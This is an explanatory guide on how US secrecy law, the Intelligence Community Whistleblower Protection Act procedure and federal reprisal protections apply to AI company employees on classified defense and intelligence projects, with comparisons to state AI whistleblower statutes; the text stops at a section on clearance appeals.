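# Whistleblowing on Classified AI Projects: Intelligence and Defense Channels Compared with AI Whistleblower Laws

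## What does classified work forbid an AI company's employee to say?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger that their organization has hidden or failed to address. When an AI company works for a US military or intelligence agency, some of what its employees know is likely to be classified, meaning that the US government has formally marked it as harmful to national security if disclosed. Telling someone not authorized to know it can be a crime, even if the danger is real.

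As of December 2026, two sets of US law are relevant to an AI company employee who does classified work. Congress and several presidents created the older set for intelligence officers, soldiers and defense contractors. It directs complaints to congressional committees and to inspectors general (IGs), officials who investigate their own agency and report to its head and to Congress. The newer set consists mainly of state statutes on AI. The most important is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which includes rules for employees who work on the gravest risks of the most powerful models. Secrecy law applies alongside both sets and determines what the employee may not say and to whom.

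### AI companies on classified networks

In mid-2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On May 1, 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced in a release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that eight companies had agreed to deploy their systems on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

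The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for cloud systems. Level 6 holds information up to the Secret level and Level 7 supports more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still finalizing details. The department's release did not include the number of company employees who would need access to classified material.

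Anthropic held one of the 2025 contracts but is missing from the 2026 list. BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies* attributed this to the company's refusal to drop limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) gave much the same account and added that Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had pulled Anthropic's Claude models from the department's platforms. Both are minor outlets, but their account fits a headline in the trade paper Defense Daily, which said that President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's AI and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth deemed the firm a supply chain risk. An Anthropic employee who had access to classified information must still keep it secret, because that duty continues after both the contract and the job end.

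A company can also encounter classified material without selling anything to the military. In June 2026 the president issued an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section, in the copy hosted by the Italian foundation Astrid, told several departments to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days. If the government shares results with a developer, some of what the developer's staff know about their own model could be classified.

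### Who classifies, and at what level

Most of the rules come from Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the order. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials with written authority may make the initial decision to classify information. They may do so only if the US government owns or controls the information, or if someone produced it by or for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities, or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

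Because of the condition about government control, research that an AI developer funds and keeps to itself normally falls outside the order, but a test report that the same researchers write for an agency can fall under it, even if the model and method are the same.

The order sets three levels by the harm that an unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Company employees apply these levels but do not set them. Anyone who summarizes or restates classified information must carry the marking over to the new document, a practice called derivative classification. A bug report or an email to a manager becomes classified once it repeats a classified fact.

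Some classified information carries restrictions beyond those of its level. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence material, usually about sources and methods, that agencies divide into compartments, each with its own access list. A special access program similarly restricts a particular class of information, military or otherwise. Under the 2009 order, only the heads or principal deputies of a few departments, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence may ordinarily create one, and only where the threat to the information is exceptional or a statute requires it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", so an employee in such a program can lawfully discuss it with very few people. An agency head may limit access within ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, to its director alone.

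### Clearances and need to know

People may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (granted them a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Company employees cannot apply for a clearance themselves. An employer with classified work must sponsor them, and the employer needs a clearance too. For most defense contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants this facility clearance after reviewing the company's ownership, foreign influence and senior managers.

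The need-to-know requirement restricts what a cleared employee can say more than clearance levels do. ISOO's text defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch that a prospective recipient requires specific classified information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An employee's own belief that someone ought to know does not meet this definition. If an engineer finds that a model on a Secret network behaves dangerously, a colleague with a Top Secret clearance who works on another project is not an authorized recipient of that information. The company's head of safety, general counsel and directors are not authorized merely because of their positions. Raising the alarm inside the company, the natural first step in most workplaces, can therefore be an unauthorized disclosure if it includes classified information.

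Under the order's emergency exception, an agency head or designee may authorize disclosure to otherwise ineligible people to meet an imminent threat to life. An employee cannot invoke this exception.

### The promise to the government

The nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, is a contract between the employee and the United States. The employer is not a party to it, and a company's own confidentiality agreement is a separate document under separate law. SB 53's limits on the contracts of frontier developers (companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) therefore do not loosen the form's restrictions.

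The signer promises never to divulge classified information without first verifying that the government has authorized the recipient. A signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified must ask an authorized official before disclosing it. A signer who breaches these obligations can lose their clearance and job. The government may also seek a court order against disclosure, and the signer assigns to the government any money earned from a breach. The obligations last indefinitely unless the government releases the signer in writing.

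Under paragraph 10 of the form, its restrictions do not override existing rights. The rights listed include communicating with Congress, reporting violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, and other whistleblower protections. Congress required such wording in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, and the Director of National Intelligence put it into a revised form the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reported that nearly 5 million cleared people were subject to the form. Paragraph 10 preserves rights that exist elsewhere in law but creates none, so it does not give an employee a lawful recipient that other rules don't already provide.

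### Criminal penalties

Federal law has no single offense of leaking. Prosecutors use several statutes, and these do not share a test.

The broadest prohibition is section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, which is part of the Espionage Act. Subsection (d) applies to people who hold information lawfully, such as cleared employees. It makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to willfully communicate material "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it. If an employee passes on information by word of mouth, with no document, the employee must also have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The word "classified" does not appear in the section, so the lack of a classification marking is not in itself a defense. The section also has no exception for disclosures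 made in the public interest. It prohibits some forms of keeping material as well as sharing it, so an employee who takes home a log file as proof could be breaking the law.

The U.S. Code's section 798 is narrower. It protects only classified information about codes, cryptographic systems and communications intelligence (the interception of other people's messages), and violations also carry up to ten years in prison. An AI system that sorts intercepted calls for an agency would probably fall under it. Congress did write an exception here. Nothing in the section forbids giving information to a regularly constituted committee of either house "upon lawful demand". This covers an employee who answers a committee's lawful demand, but it does not obviously cover one who volunteers information, and that employee would need to rely on some other rule.

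The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has separate rules for nuclear weapons data, which it calls Restricted Data, and the 2009 order does not change them. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, even if no official has classified it, and it remains so until the government removes it from the category. On the government's reading, a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon could therefore produce Restricted Data before any official has seen the output. The offense in OpenJurist's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* expressly covers current and former employees of an agency's contractors, and carries a fine of up to $12,500 in the official U.S. Code. Disclosure with intent to injure the United States can bring life imprisonment under the companion provision in OpenJurist's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

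President Trump added to the pressure on employers on November 20, 2026, when he signed *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), contractors must tell the White House and their agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and must obey instructions to withhold what the executive considers privileged. If they refuse, they risk losing their contracts and their eligibility for new ones. The order concerns privilege, which is separate from classification, and the duties the firm describes fall on companies. Those duties don't obviously cover an employee who approaches a congressional committee on her own initiative, though Arnold & Porter warns that the order's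 broad wording leaves its scope unclear.

### Publishing after the job ends

Some employees must also submit their writing to the government before anyone else reads it. The agreement for sensitive compartmented information requires this prepublication review for writing that touches on compartmented work. Standard Form 312, a separate agreement, generally does not.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had promised to publish nothing about the agency without clearance, then published a book on its activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The Supreme Court held that he had breached a fiduciary obligation and awarded the government the proceeds. The trial court had also barred him from future breaches, according to the text at Justia. The decision is severe because the book's contents were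 treated as unclassified for the purposes of the case, and Snepp was penalized for skipping the review.

The ruling has limits. A later Justice Department opinion concluded that courts would often refuse to enforce another agency's sweeping clearance rules, notably when applied to information already disclosed or to personal opinions from people without regular access to classified information. A cleared AI engineer has regular access, so that conclusion is less reassuring for them than for a colleague who never joined the project.

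### Why the employee cannot decide alone

An employee who is convinced that a fact is not really secret may well be right. In an October 2026 memo on automating classification, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained of "incorrect classifications", and ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also reported an Air Force notice that described high error rates and frequent overclassification. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

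Authorized holders who think information is improperly classified may challenge its classification through agency procedures, which must protect them from retribution, and may appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several agencies. They may not disclose the information in the meantime. A leak does not declassify the information it reveals, so employees may not discuss it freely even after it has been published elsewhere. Contractor staff who produce something they believe requires classification must safeguard it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

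Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone, and that association meets the ordinary standard for classification. For example, a company may have publicly announced a model, a job advertisement may name a military base, and an engineer's calendar may show monthly visits there. Each item may be harmless alone, but a complaint that includes all three could reveal which program uses the model. Whistleblowers who include dates, places and versions to make an allegation credible run more of this risk than those who are vague.

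Under the 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody is liable under the form for disclosing information if nothing more than "pure speculation" suggests that it is classified. People who work on a classified project will seldom be able to claim this exception.

### Channel and protection

The law forbids disclosing classified information to anyone who is not an authorized recipient. Before reporting a danger, a cleared employee therefore needs both a reporting channel, which makes the disclosure lawful, and separate reprisal protection, which forbids an employer or agency to punish someone for a protected disclosure. Despite its title, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) mainly provides a channel, a procedure for taking classified complaints of "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. Presidential Policy Directive 19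 of 2012 (PPD-19) provides protection by forbidding reprisal against people with access to classified information who report through approved channels.

An employee with a lawful channel but no protection against retaliation may tell an inspector general and then lose the job for it. Under state AI statutes, the likelier danger is having protection without a channel. A state legislature can forbid a company to fire someone for warning a state official, but it cannot give that official a need to know, because the federal executive branch reserves that decision for itself. An employee who relied on the state statute alone and included classified details in the warning could, in principle, have a good claim against the company for the firing and still face federal prosecution for the disclosure.

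## How does a complaint about a classified intelligence program reach Congress?

Federal law provides a route to Congress for some classified complaints. Under the ICWPA, an employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who passes it to the agency head, who must forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Employees of contractors, including AI companies, may also use the procedure. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", a category that centers on serious problems in an intelligence activity.

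### Why Congress acted in 1998

Before the Act, intelligence officers who wanted to tell Congress about wrongdoing either asked their managers for permission or went to a committee without it. According to the House Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), managers might discourage direct approaches but did not, so far as the committee knew, punish officers who made them. That informal arrangement began to break down in November 1996. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a memorandum that month that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to pass national security information to a member of Congress without official approval. The office reasoned that the president, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch, must have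 "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over such information.

The Senate responded with a provision directing the president to tell employees that they could lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing to an oversight committee. The administration threatened a veto. In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 to pass a modified version as a separate bill, and the administration again called it unconstitutional.

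Representative Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, instead asked junior and mid-level officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. They wanted a protected path through their own agencies' inspectors general, and psychologists working in the intelligence agencies gave the committee similar advice. In July 1998 the CIA issued a regulation along these lines, but it covered only the CIA's employees and let the director block a disclosure.

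Goss's first draft also let agency heads block disclosures in exceptional cases and made the new procedure the only way to report. The committee dropped both features after two hearings. Government lawyers had warned that a disclosure might, for example, alert an espionage suspect to an investigation. The committee found such examples compelling but expected agency heads to bring those concerns to it directly. It did not settle what would happen to employees who bypassed the procedure and went to the committee on their own.

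Congress enacted the procedure in October 1998 as part of the annual intelligence authorization act. DeVine (2024) notes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, that in the Act's findings Congress claims a "need to know" about alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch. The executive branch reserves for itself the decision about who needs to know. The Act largely avoided this dispute by having the agency head, an executive official, deliver the classified complaint to Congress.

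### Who may file, and with which inspector general

Three sections of the U.S. Code set out the procedure: 5 U.S.C. § 416 for most agencies, 50 U.S.C. § 3517 for the CIA, and 50 U.S.C. § 3033 for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG). The IC IG's office is under the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the 18 agencies and offices that legally make up the intelligence community.

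| Agency for which the company works | Inspector general who may receive the complaint |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office | Defense Department IG, or the agency's own IG as designee |
| CIA | CIA IG |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | Justice Department IG |
| Any element of the intelligence community | IC IG |

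The last row overlaps with the others. Section 416 allows the IC IG to receive complaints from employees of any "contractor to the intelligence community", according to PolicyRisk's copy of *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, updated in September 2026. An engineer whose company works for the NSA can therefore choose between the Defense Department IG and the IC IG. If both have jurisdiction to investigate, they must decide which of them will.

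Former employees can also use the procedure if their complaint relates to the period when they were employed. Congress added this rule to section 416 in December 2024, so an engineer can still file after resigning or after the company has lost its contract.

Another December 2024 change makes the employee's first disclosure lawful. Anyone may disclose classified information to the inspector general of an intelligence element if they follow the applicable security procedures. The disclosure counts as authorized even if the person had no clearance or authority to see the material. That would help an engineer who comes across output from a compartment they have no access to. According to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, such a disclosure breaches neither the nondisclosure agreement nor section 798, the criminal provision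 on codes and communications intelligence. The rules on storing and removing classified material still apply, so the engineer must use secure means.

### From the inspector general to the committees

The current code sets out these steps:

1. The employee submits the complaint in writing. The inspector general must give reasonable help with this and, if a written submission is not feasible, must make a written record of an oral one.
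2. The employee confirms to the inspector general that they intend to report the matter to Congress.
3. Within 14 calendar days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the complaint "appears credible". The inspector general then sends the complaint, with notice of the decision, to the agency head. The IC IG sends it to the Director of National Intelligence.
4. Within seven calendar days of receiving it, the agency head forwards everything to the two intelligence committees and may add comments.

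The inspector general must also tell the employee about each action within three days of taking it.

The 14 days now run from the day the employee confirms the intent to go to Congress, so they don't begin if the employee files a complaint and never mentions Congress. Until December 2024, they ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint. After confirmation, the two deadlines add up to 21 days. If the employee files with a designee, such as the NSA's own inspector general, the designee may take up to seven more days to pass the complaint to the Defense Department IG.

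"Appears credible" is a modest standard. The House Intelligence Committee intended to give inspectors general only a limited ability to judge the allegations as the employee reported them. The committee proposed 60 days for the decision, and Congress cut that to 14. Two weeks is enough to check whether an engineer worked on a program and had access to the facts alleged, but probably not to test independently whether a model behaves as the engineer claims.

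It is less clear what happens to a complaint that the inspector general does not find credible. The 1998 Act told the inspector general to forward a complaint if it appeared credible. Congress replaced that condition in 2001. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency*, the CIA provision, the new wording tells the inspector general to send notice of the determination, together with the complaint, "upon making such a determination". Read literally, the agency head, and then Congress, should receive a complaint even if the inspector general doubts it. DeVine, however, describes a duty to forward only credible complaints. An employee whose complaint the inspector general rejects therefore cannot be sure that the committees will see it.

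Under section 416, an agency head who has a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for agencies within the Defense Department, to the secretary of defense as well. Those officials then have the same seven days. The rule's weakness is that the agency head decides whether the conflict exists. Section 3033 has no equivalent rule for complaints that go from the IC IG to the Director of National Intelligence, even if the director is the person accused.

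### If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible

An employee may contact either or both intelligence committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or sends the agency head an inaccurate version of it. According to the committee's account of the 1998 bill, the employee alone judges whether the version is accurate.

Before contacting the committees, the employee must send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the planned contact. The employee must then get directions from the agency head, again through the inspector general, on how to make contact securely, and follow them. Committee members and staff who receive the complaint do so in their official capacity.

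The agency head has no formal veto, because the directions cover only how the employee contacts Congress. But the code sets no deadline for giving them, and it bars courts from reviewing the agency head's actions. An official who is slow, or who is the subject of the complaint, can therefore delay the fallback route too. One complaint from 2025 was slow to reach Congress. An employee who stops waiting and contacts a committee without directions is outside the procedure, in a position that the House committee left unresolved in 1998.

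Anyone who has submitted a complaint may, without waiting for directions, tell any member or staff member of the intelligence committees that they did so, to which inspector general, and on what date. They may not reveal the contents this way, but a committee that knows a complaint exists can ask the inspector general about its status.

### What counts as an urgent concern

Section 3033 prints the definition in its current form. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy updated in April 2026, lists three kinds of urgent concern:

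1. a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" of the federal government, provided that it is a matter of national security;
2. a "false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress" on a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity;
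3. an act of "reprisal or threat of reprisal" against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

The first kind excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". That covers an engineer's belief that no AI model should help select surveillance targets, but an engineer who finds that a model selects people whom the agency's own rules forbid targeting can report a deficiency, and possibly a violation of law. The definition of the second kind does not specify who must have made the false statement, so it would seem to cover a company executive who misled a committee about an intelligence program, as well as an agency official who did so.

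In 2019 a dispute arose over who decides which complaints qualify. An employee of an intelligence agency complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The IC IG found the complaint credible and urgent because it considered the call relevant to the intelligence community's work to protect elections. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. DeVine reports its two main grounds: the president was not a member of the intelligence community, and his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The office wrote that the provision "does not cover every alleged violation of federal law or other abuse". On that view the acting director had no duty to forward the complaint, and he held it until September 25, 2019, well past the seven-day deadline.

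Congress responded in March 2022 by giving the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority", within the executive branch, to determine whether it is an urgent concern. An agency's lawyers can no longer overrule that decision. In December 2022 Congress also dropped the requirement that a complaint to the IC IG concern an activity within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence, which removed the statutory basis for one of the grounds used in 2019. The White House Counsel's Office had also advised in 2019 that executive privilege covered much of the complaint, and the amendments do not address privilege. Another remaining problem is that if an inspector general decides a complaint is not an urgent concern, no one else in the executive branch can reverse that decision.

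The code lets an employee go directly to the congressional committees only if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not transmit it accurately. A complaint that is credible but not "urgent" fits neither case neatly, which creates a problem if the director refuses to forward it. Michael Atkinson, the IC IG in 2019, told the House committee that the director's office had previously forwarded such complaints anyway. DeVine argues from the Act's findings that Congress wanted employees to be able to reach the committees whether or not an official considered the matter urgent. That is a fair reading of the Act's purpose, but the findings are not operative rules, and an earlier director's practice does not bind the next one.

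### Copies of the code that differ

Employees who look up section 416 may find different versions of it. Congress re-enacted the section on December 27, 2022, using the law as it stood in October 2021, so the main text omits both amendments made in 2022. It still limits the first kind of urgent concern to activities "involving classified information", a condition Congress had removed four days earlier, and it does not mention the inspector general's sole authority. Both changes appear only in a note headed "Amendments Not Shown in Text". DeVine treats both as law and describes the definition of urgent concern as substantively the same in all three sections. Section 3033 does not have this problem because Congress did not re-enact it.

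The changes of December 2024 are a second source of confusion. The official U.S. Code print of June 2024 has the older rule, under which the 14 days run from receipt. So does the copy on the Civic Source site, which is labeled as last updated in March 2026. That page lists its text as current only through Public Law 118-3, which predates the December 2024 changes, and omits the note on the 2022 amendments. The quickest way to spot an outdated copy is to check whether it lacks subsection (i), on disclosing classified information to an inspector general.

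### Three AI contracts

Sections 416 and 3033 do not define "intelligence activity." An AI company's employee must therefore work out whether the term covers the project and, separately, whether the company counts as an intelligence agency contractor.

The easiest case is a model that a company supplies to an intelligence agency. Suppose the NSA uses the model to summarize intercepted calls, and an engineer at the company finds that it invents passages that analysts then rely on. The engineer has a clear route to the Defense Department IG or the IC IG, because the company is an NSA contractor and intercepting and analyzing foreign communications is clearly an intelligence activity. The engineer would still have to show that the problem is "serious or flagrant". The same route would probably be open if the company were at fault, for instance because managers had hidden failed tests from the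 agency, since the definition doesn't depend on who caused the deficiency.

A planning tool for a military command is much harder to fit under section 416. Suppose the tool proposes routes and timings for a strike, and its errors put civilians at risk. Military planning draws on intelligence but is not ordinarily an intelligence activity, and a command that plans operations is not one of the four defense agencies named in the section. The section also covers other units that the president has determined to have foreign intelligence or counterintelligence as their principal function, but that would not describe such a command. If the company has no other contract with an intelligence agency, the engineer is probably not eligible to file.

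The answer could change if the fault were in the intelligence that the tool receives. If a Defense Intelligence Agency system mislabeled buildings and the planning tool repeated the labels, the defect would relate to an intelligence activity. An inspector general who started from the agency's mission, as the IC IG did in 2019, might also accept a complaint about the tool itself. An inspector general who followed the Office of Legal Counsel would ask whether the conduct was itself an intelligence activity, and would probably decline the complaint. Since 2022, nobody else in the executive branch has been able to overrule either decision.

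Classified testing of a company's own model is the least certain of the three. The president ordered cyber benchmarks in June 2026. If an intelligence agency runs them under a contract with the developer, the developer's staff are employees of a contractor and could argue that a serious flaw in the testing is a flaw in the agency's operations. That argument weakens or fails if the developer takes part without a contract or a civilian department runs the tests.

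Even under an intelligence contract, the procedure may not cover the danger that most worries the employee. Suppose the tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the company decides to release it anyway. That commercial decision about a private product would be difficult to present as an urgent concern, because section 3033 now refers to an intelligence activity "of the Federal Government". Congress added those words in December 2022, in an amendment that otherwise widened the definition. If officials hid the test results from the intelligence committees, that would be a better candidate under the second kind of urgent concern, but only if the testing was itself an intelligence activity.

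Section 3033 also gives the IC IG a broader power to receive complaints from "any person" about activities within the director's responsibilities, including those that pose a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. Such a complaint does not trigger the 14-day and seven-day deadlines. However, if the IC IG learns of a particularly serious or flagrant problem in one of the director's programs, the office must report it to the director immediately, and the director must send that report to the committees within seven days. The IC IG, rather than the employee, decides whether to use this route.

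### Where the procedure stops

The work a complaint concerns can continue while the complaint moves through these steps. The agency head must forward the complaint but does not have to suspend the model, repair it or warn its users. This procedure requires the inspector general to judge whether the complaint is credible, but not to investigate further. If the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community opens an investigation, the Director of National Intelligence may stop it to protect vital national security interests, but must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

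The procedure includes no penalty for a missed deadline. The code bars judicial review of what agency heads and inspectors general do under the procedure, so an employee whose complaint is stuck cannot rely on a court to order its release. Employees can use the procedure to report reprisal, but the prohibitions on reprisal are in other rules, such as PPD-19.

Filing a complaint can also bring in prosecutors, because the IC IG must report allegations of federal crimes involving intelligence programs to the attorney general. The office must normally protect the identity of an intelligence community employee who complains, but it may disclose the name if it finds this unavoidable during an investigation, or to the Justice Department officials who decide whether to prosecute. An engineer who helped build the system in question has reason to consult a lawyer with the right clearance before filing.

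Under this process, a complaint can go only to the two intelligence committees. The employee cannot use it to reach the armed services committees, which oversee the military, or their own senators and representative, unless those members sit on an intelligence committee. The law imposes no further duties once the complaint arrives, so neither committee has to investigate, hold a hearing, question the agency or reply to the employee. A committee can demand answers from officials and write conditions into the next intelligence authorization act, but its members decide whether to act, and the employee has no right to learn what they decided.

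## What protects a contractor's employee from reprisal or the loss of a clearance?

An AI company's employee who reports a danger on a government project has some federal protection from reprisal, and how much depends mainly on which agency is the customer. On an ordinary defense contract, an employee whom the company punishes for reporting can eventually sue it before a jury. On an intelligence contract, the law forbids much the same reprisals but leaves enforcement to the executive branch. If an agency takes away the employee's clearance, all the appeals Congress provided are inside the government.

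### Laws that cover only the government's own staff

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the best-known federal law on the subject, does not cover company staff, even those who work beside federal employees on the same project. It forbids federal managers to punish agency employees or job applicants for reporting wrongdoing. One clause, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices*, covers some classified reports to Congress, as long as the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the report does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. The Act also specifically excludes the staff of intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

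The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 has a similar limit. It protects the right of "employees" to petition Congress and give it information, but its title of the U.S. Code defines an employee, roughly, as someone appointed to the federal civil service. A contractor's engineer may write to her representative, but the Act does not stop her company from firing her for doing so.

Other rules do reach contractors' staff. They differ most in what an employee can do once a reprisal has happened.

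| Rule | Contractors' staff it covers | Time limit for the employee | Remedy | Can the employee sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-19 (clearance part) | Cleared staff of federal contractors | Set by agency procedures | Correction by the agency; a review panel may recommend it | No |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3234 | Staff of contractors to six named intelligence agencies and any others the president designates | None in the statute | Left to the president | No provision for it |
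| 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j) | Staff of any agency's contractors, against clearance decisions by officials | 90 days to appeal within the agency, then 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence | Corrective action, with damages up to $300,000 | No |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Staff of Defense Department and NASA contractors, with an exclusion for intelligence work | Three years | Reinstatement, back pay and other damages, legal costs | Yes, after a denial or 210 days |
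| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | Staff of federal contractors and grantees generally, with the same exclusion | Three years | The same as § 4701 | Yes, after a denial or 210 days |
| 10 U.S.C. § 6242 (formerly 50 U.S.C. § 2702) | Staff of Energy Department contractors engaged in its defense activities | None in the statute | The energy secretary orders the company to undo the reprisal | No provision for it |

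### Reprisal on an intelligence contract

President Obama issued PPD-19 in October 2012. One part covers personnel actions, such as firing and demotion, and another covers access to classified information. The part on personnel actions protects employees serving in intelligence agencies and is usually read as excluding contractors' staff.

Congress put the ban on retaliatory personnel actions into statute in July 2014, again for agency employees only. In January 2018 it extended the ban to contractors' employees, which the Congressional Research Service described as a response to perceived gaps. The provision covering them is now 50 U.S.C. § 3234(c), in the section titled *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

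Subsection (c) bars both agency officials and the company's own managers from using their authority over personnel to punish a contractor's or subcontractor's employee for a protected disclosure, or threatening to do so. The forbidden actions include firing, demotion, a bad performance review, a pay cut, reassignment and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions".

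To qualify, the employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these:

- a violation of federal law, rule or regulation;
- mismanagement, a gross waste of funds or an abuse of authority;
- a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase that matters most when the dangerous practice is legal.

Until March 2022 only "gross" mismanagement counted. An engineer who complains that a company deployed a model carelessly no longer has to show that the carelessness was extreme.

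The permitted recipients are mostly people inside the chain of authority. They include a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, a supervisor at the company or contracting agency responsible for the subject, and the heads of both organizations. The employee may also go to the agency's inspector general, the IC IG, the Director of National Intelligence, or either congressional intelligence committee and its members. Congress added the company's own responsible supervisors in December 2022. Before that, an engineer who raised a problem with, say, her company's vice president for government projects had weaker protection than one who took it to an agency official.

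These protections apply only to a "lawful" disclosure, and being on the list of recipients does not give anyone a need to know. The ICWPA procedure provides a lawful route in some cases, and section 3234 separately protects employees who follow it.

A disclosure does not lose protection under this section because the employee made it orally, off duty or long after the events, or made it to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing. It also does not lose protection because reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety testers at AI companies, who routinely write up what a model does wrong. A company cannot defend a reprisal by showing that an agency official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to issue, and did issue, a directive that left the company no choice.

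The section is much weaker on enforcement. It only directs the president to provide for enforcement, consistent "to the fullest extent possible" with the procedures for federal employees. It sets no filing deadline, lists no remedies and gives employees no right to sue the company. Federal employees outside the intelligence agencies can take a reprisal case to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order an agency to reinstate them, and then to a court. An intelligence contractor's employee usually has to start with an inspector general, and Congress has not specified what that inspector general can make the company do.

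Congress last amended the section in December 2024, mainly to update the list of inspectors general and some cross-references. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes that year's intelligence act, whose table of contents lists four sections on AI and none on whistleblowers.

An employee on an intelligence contract may still be able to sue if the problem is fraud. The False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that cheat the government, forbids retaliation against people who lawfully try to stop such cheating. It has no exclusion for intelligence work, and an employee can sue the employer within three years for reinstatement and double back pay without going to an inspector general first. The act would help an engineer who tried to stop managers from billing an agency for safety tests nobody had run, but not one who reported that an honestly tested model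 was dangerous.

### When the agency takes the clearance

A company that wants to punish a cleared employee has to do it openly, by firing or reassigning them. An agency can withdraw the employee's clearance, which ends their work on every classified project and lets the company say it had no job left to offer.

The second part of PPD-19 forbids officials to take an action affecting an employee's eligibility for access to classified information in reprisal for a protected disclosure. The directive relies on a 1995 executive order on such access, which defines "employee" to include contractors' staff. The guide *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, on the federal inspectors general's shared website, advises that an employee who suspects reprisal can complain to the agency's inspector general.

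A later president can rewrite or revoke a directive, so the statutory version gives firmer protection. Congress enacted it in July 2014 as section 3341(j) of title 50 and amended it in 2018 to name contractors' employees explicitly. It applies to the contractors of any federal agency, including contractors whose work is unrelated to intelligence, and protects disclosures on the same subjects as section 3234.

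Section 3341(j), which covers clearances, protects reports to a supervisor in the employee's direct chain of command, a responsible supervisor at the contracting agency, an inspector general, the agency head or the Director of National Intelligence. It also protects complaints under the ICWPA procedure. Unlike section 3234, it does not list the contractor's other managers. An engineer who reports a hazard to the company's head of government programs, outside her own line of management, is therefore clearly protected if the company demotes her for it, but her protection is doubtful if an agency official cancels her clearance for the same report.

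This rule binds only agency personnel, but it covers more than their decisions about clearances, because an "access determination" includes deciding whether someone has a need to know. An agency official who leaves an engineer's clearance intact but removes her from a project's access list in reprisal would seem to violate it.

The appeal goes through several steps:

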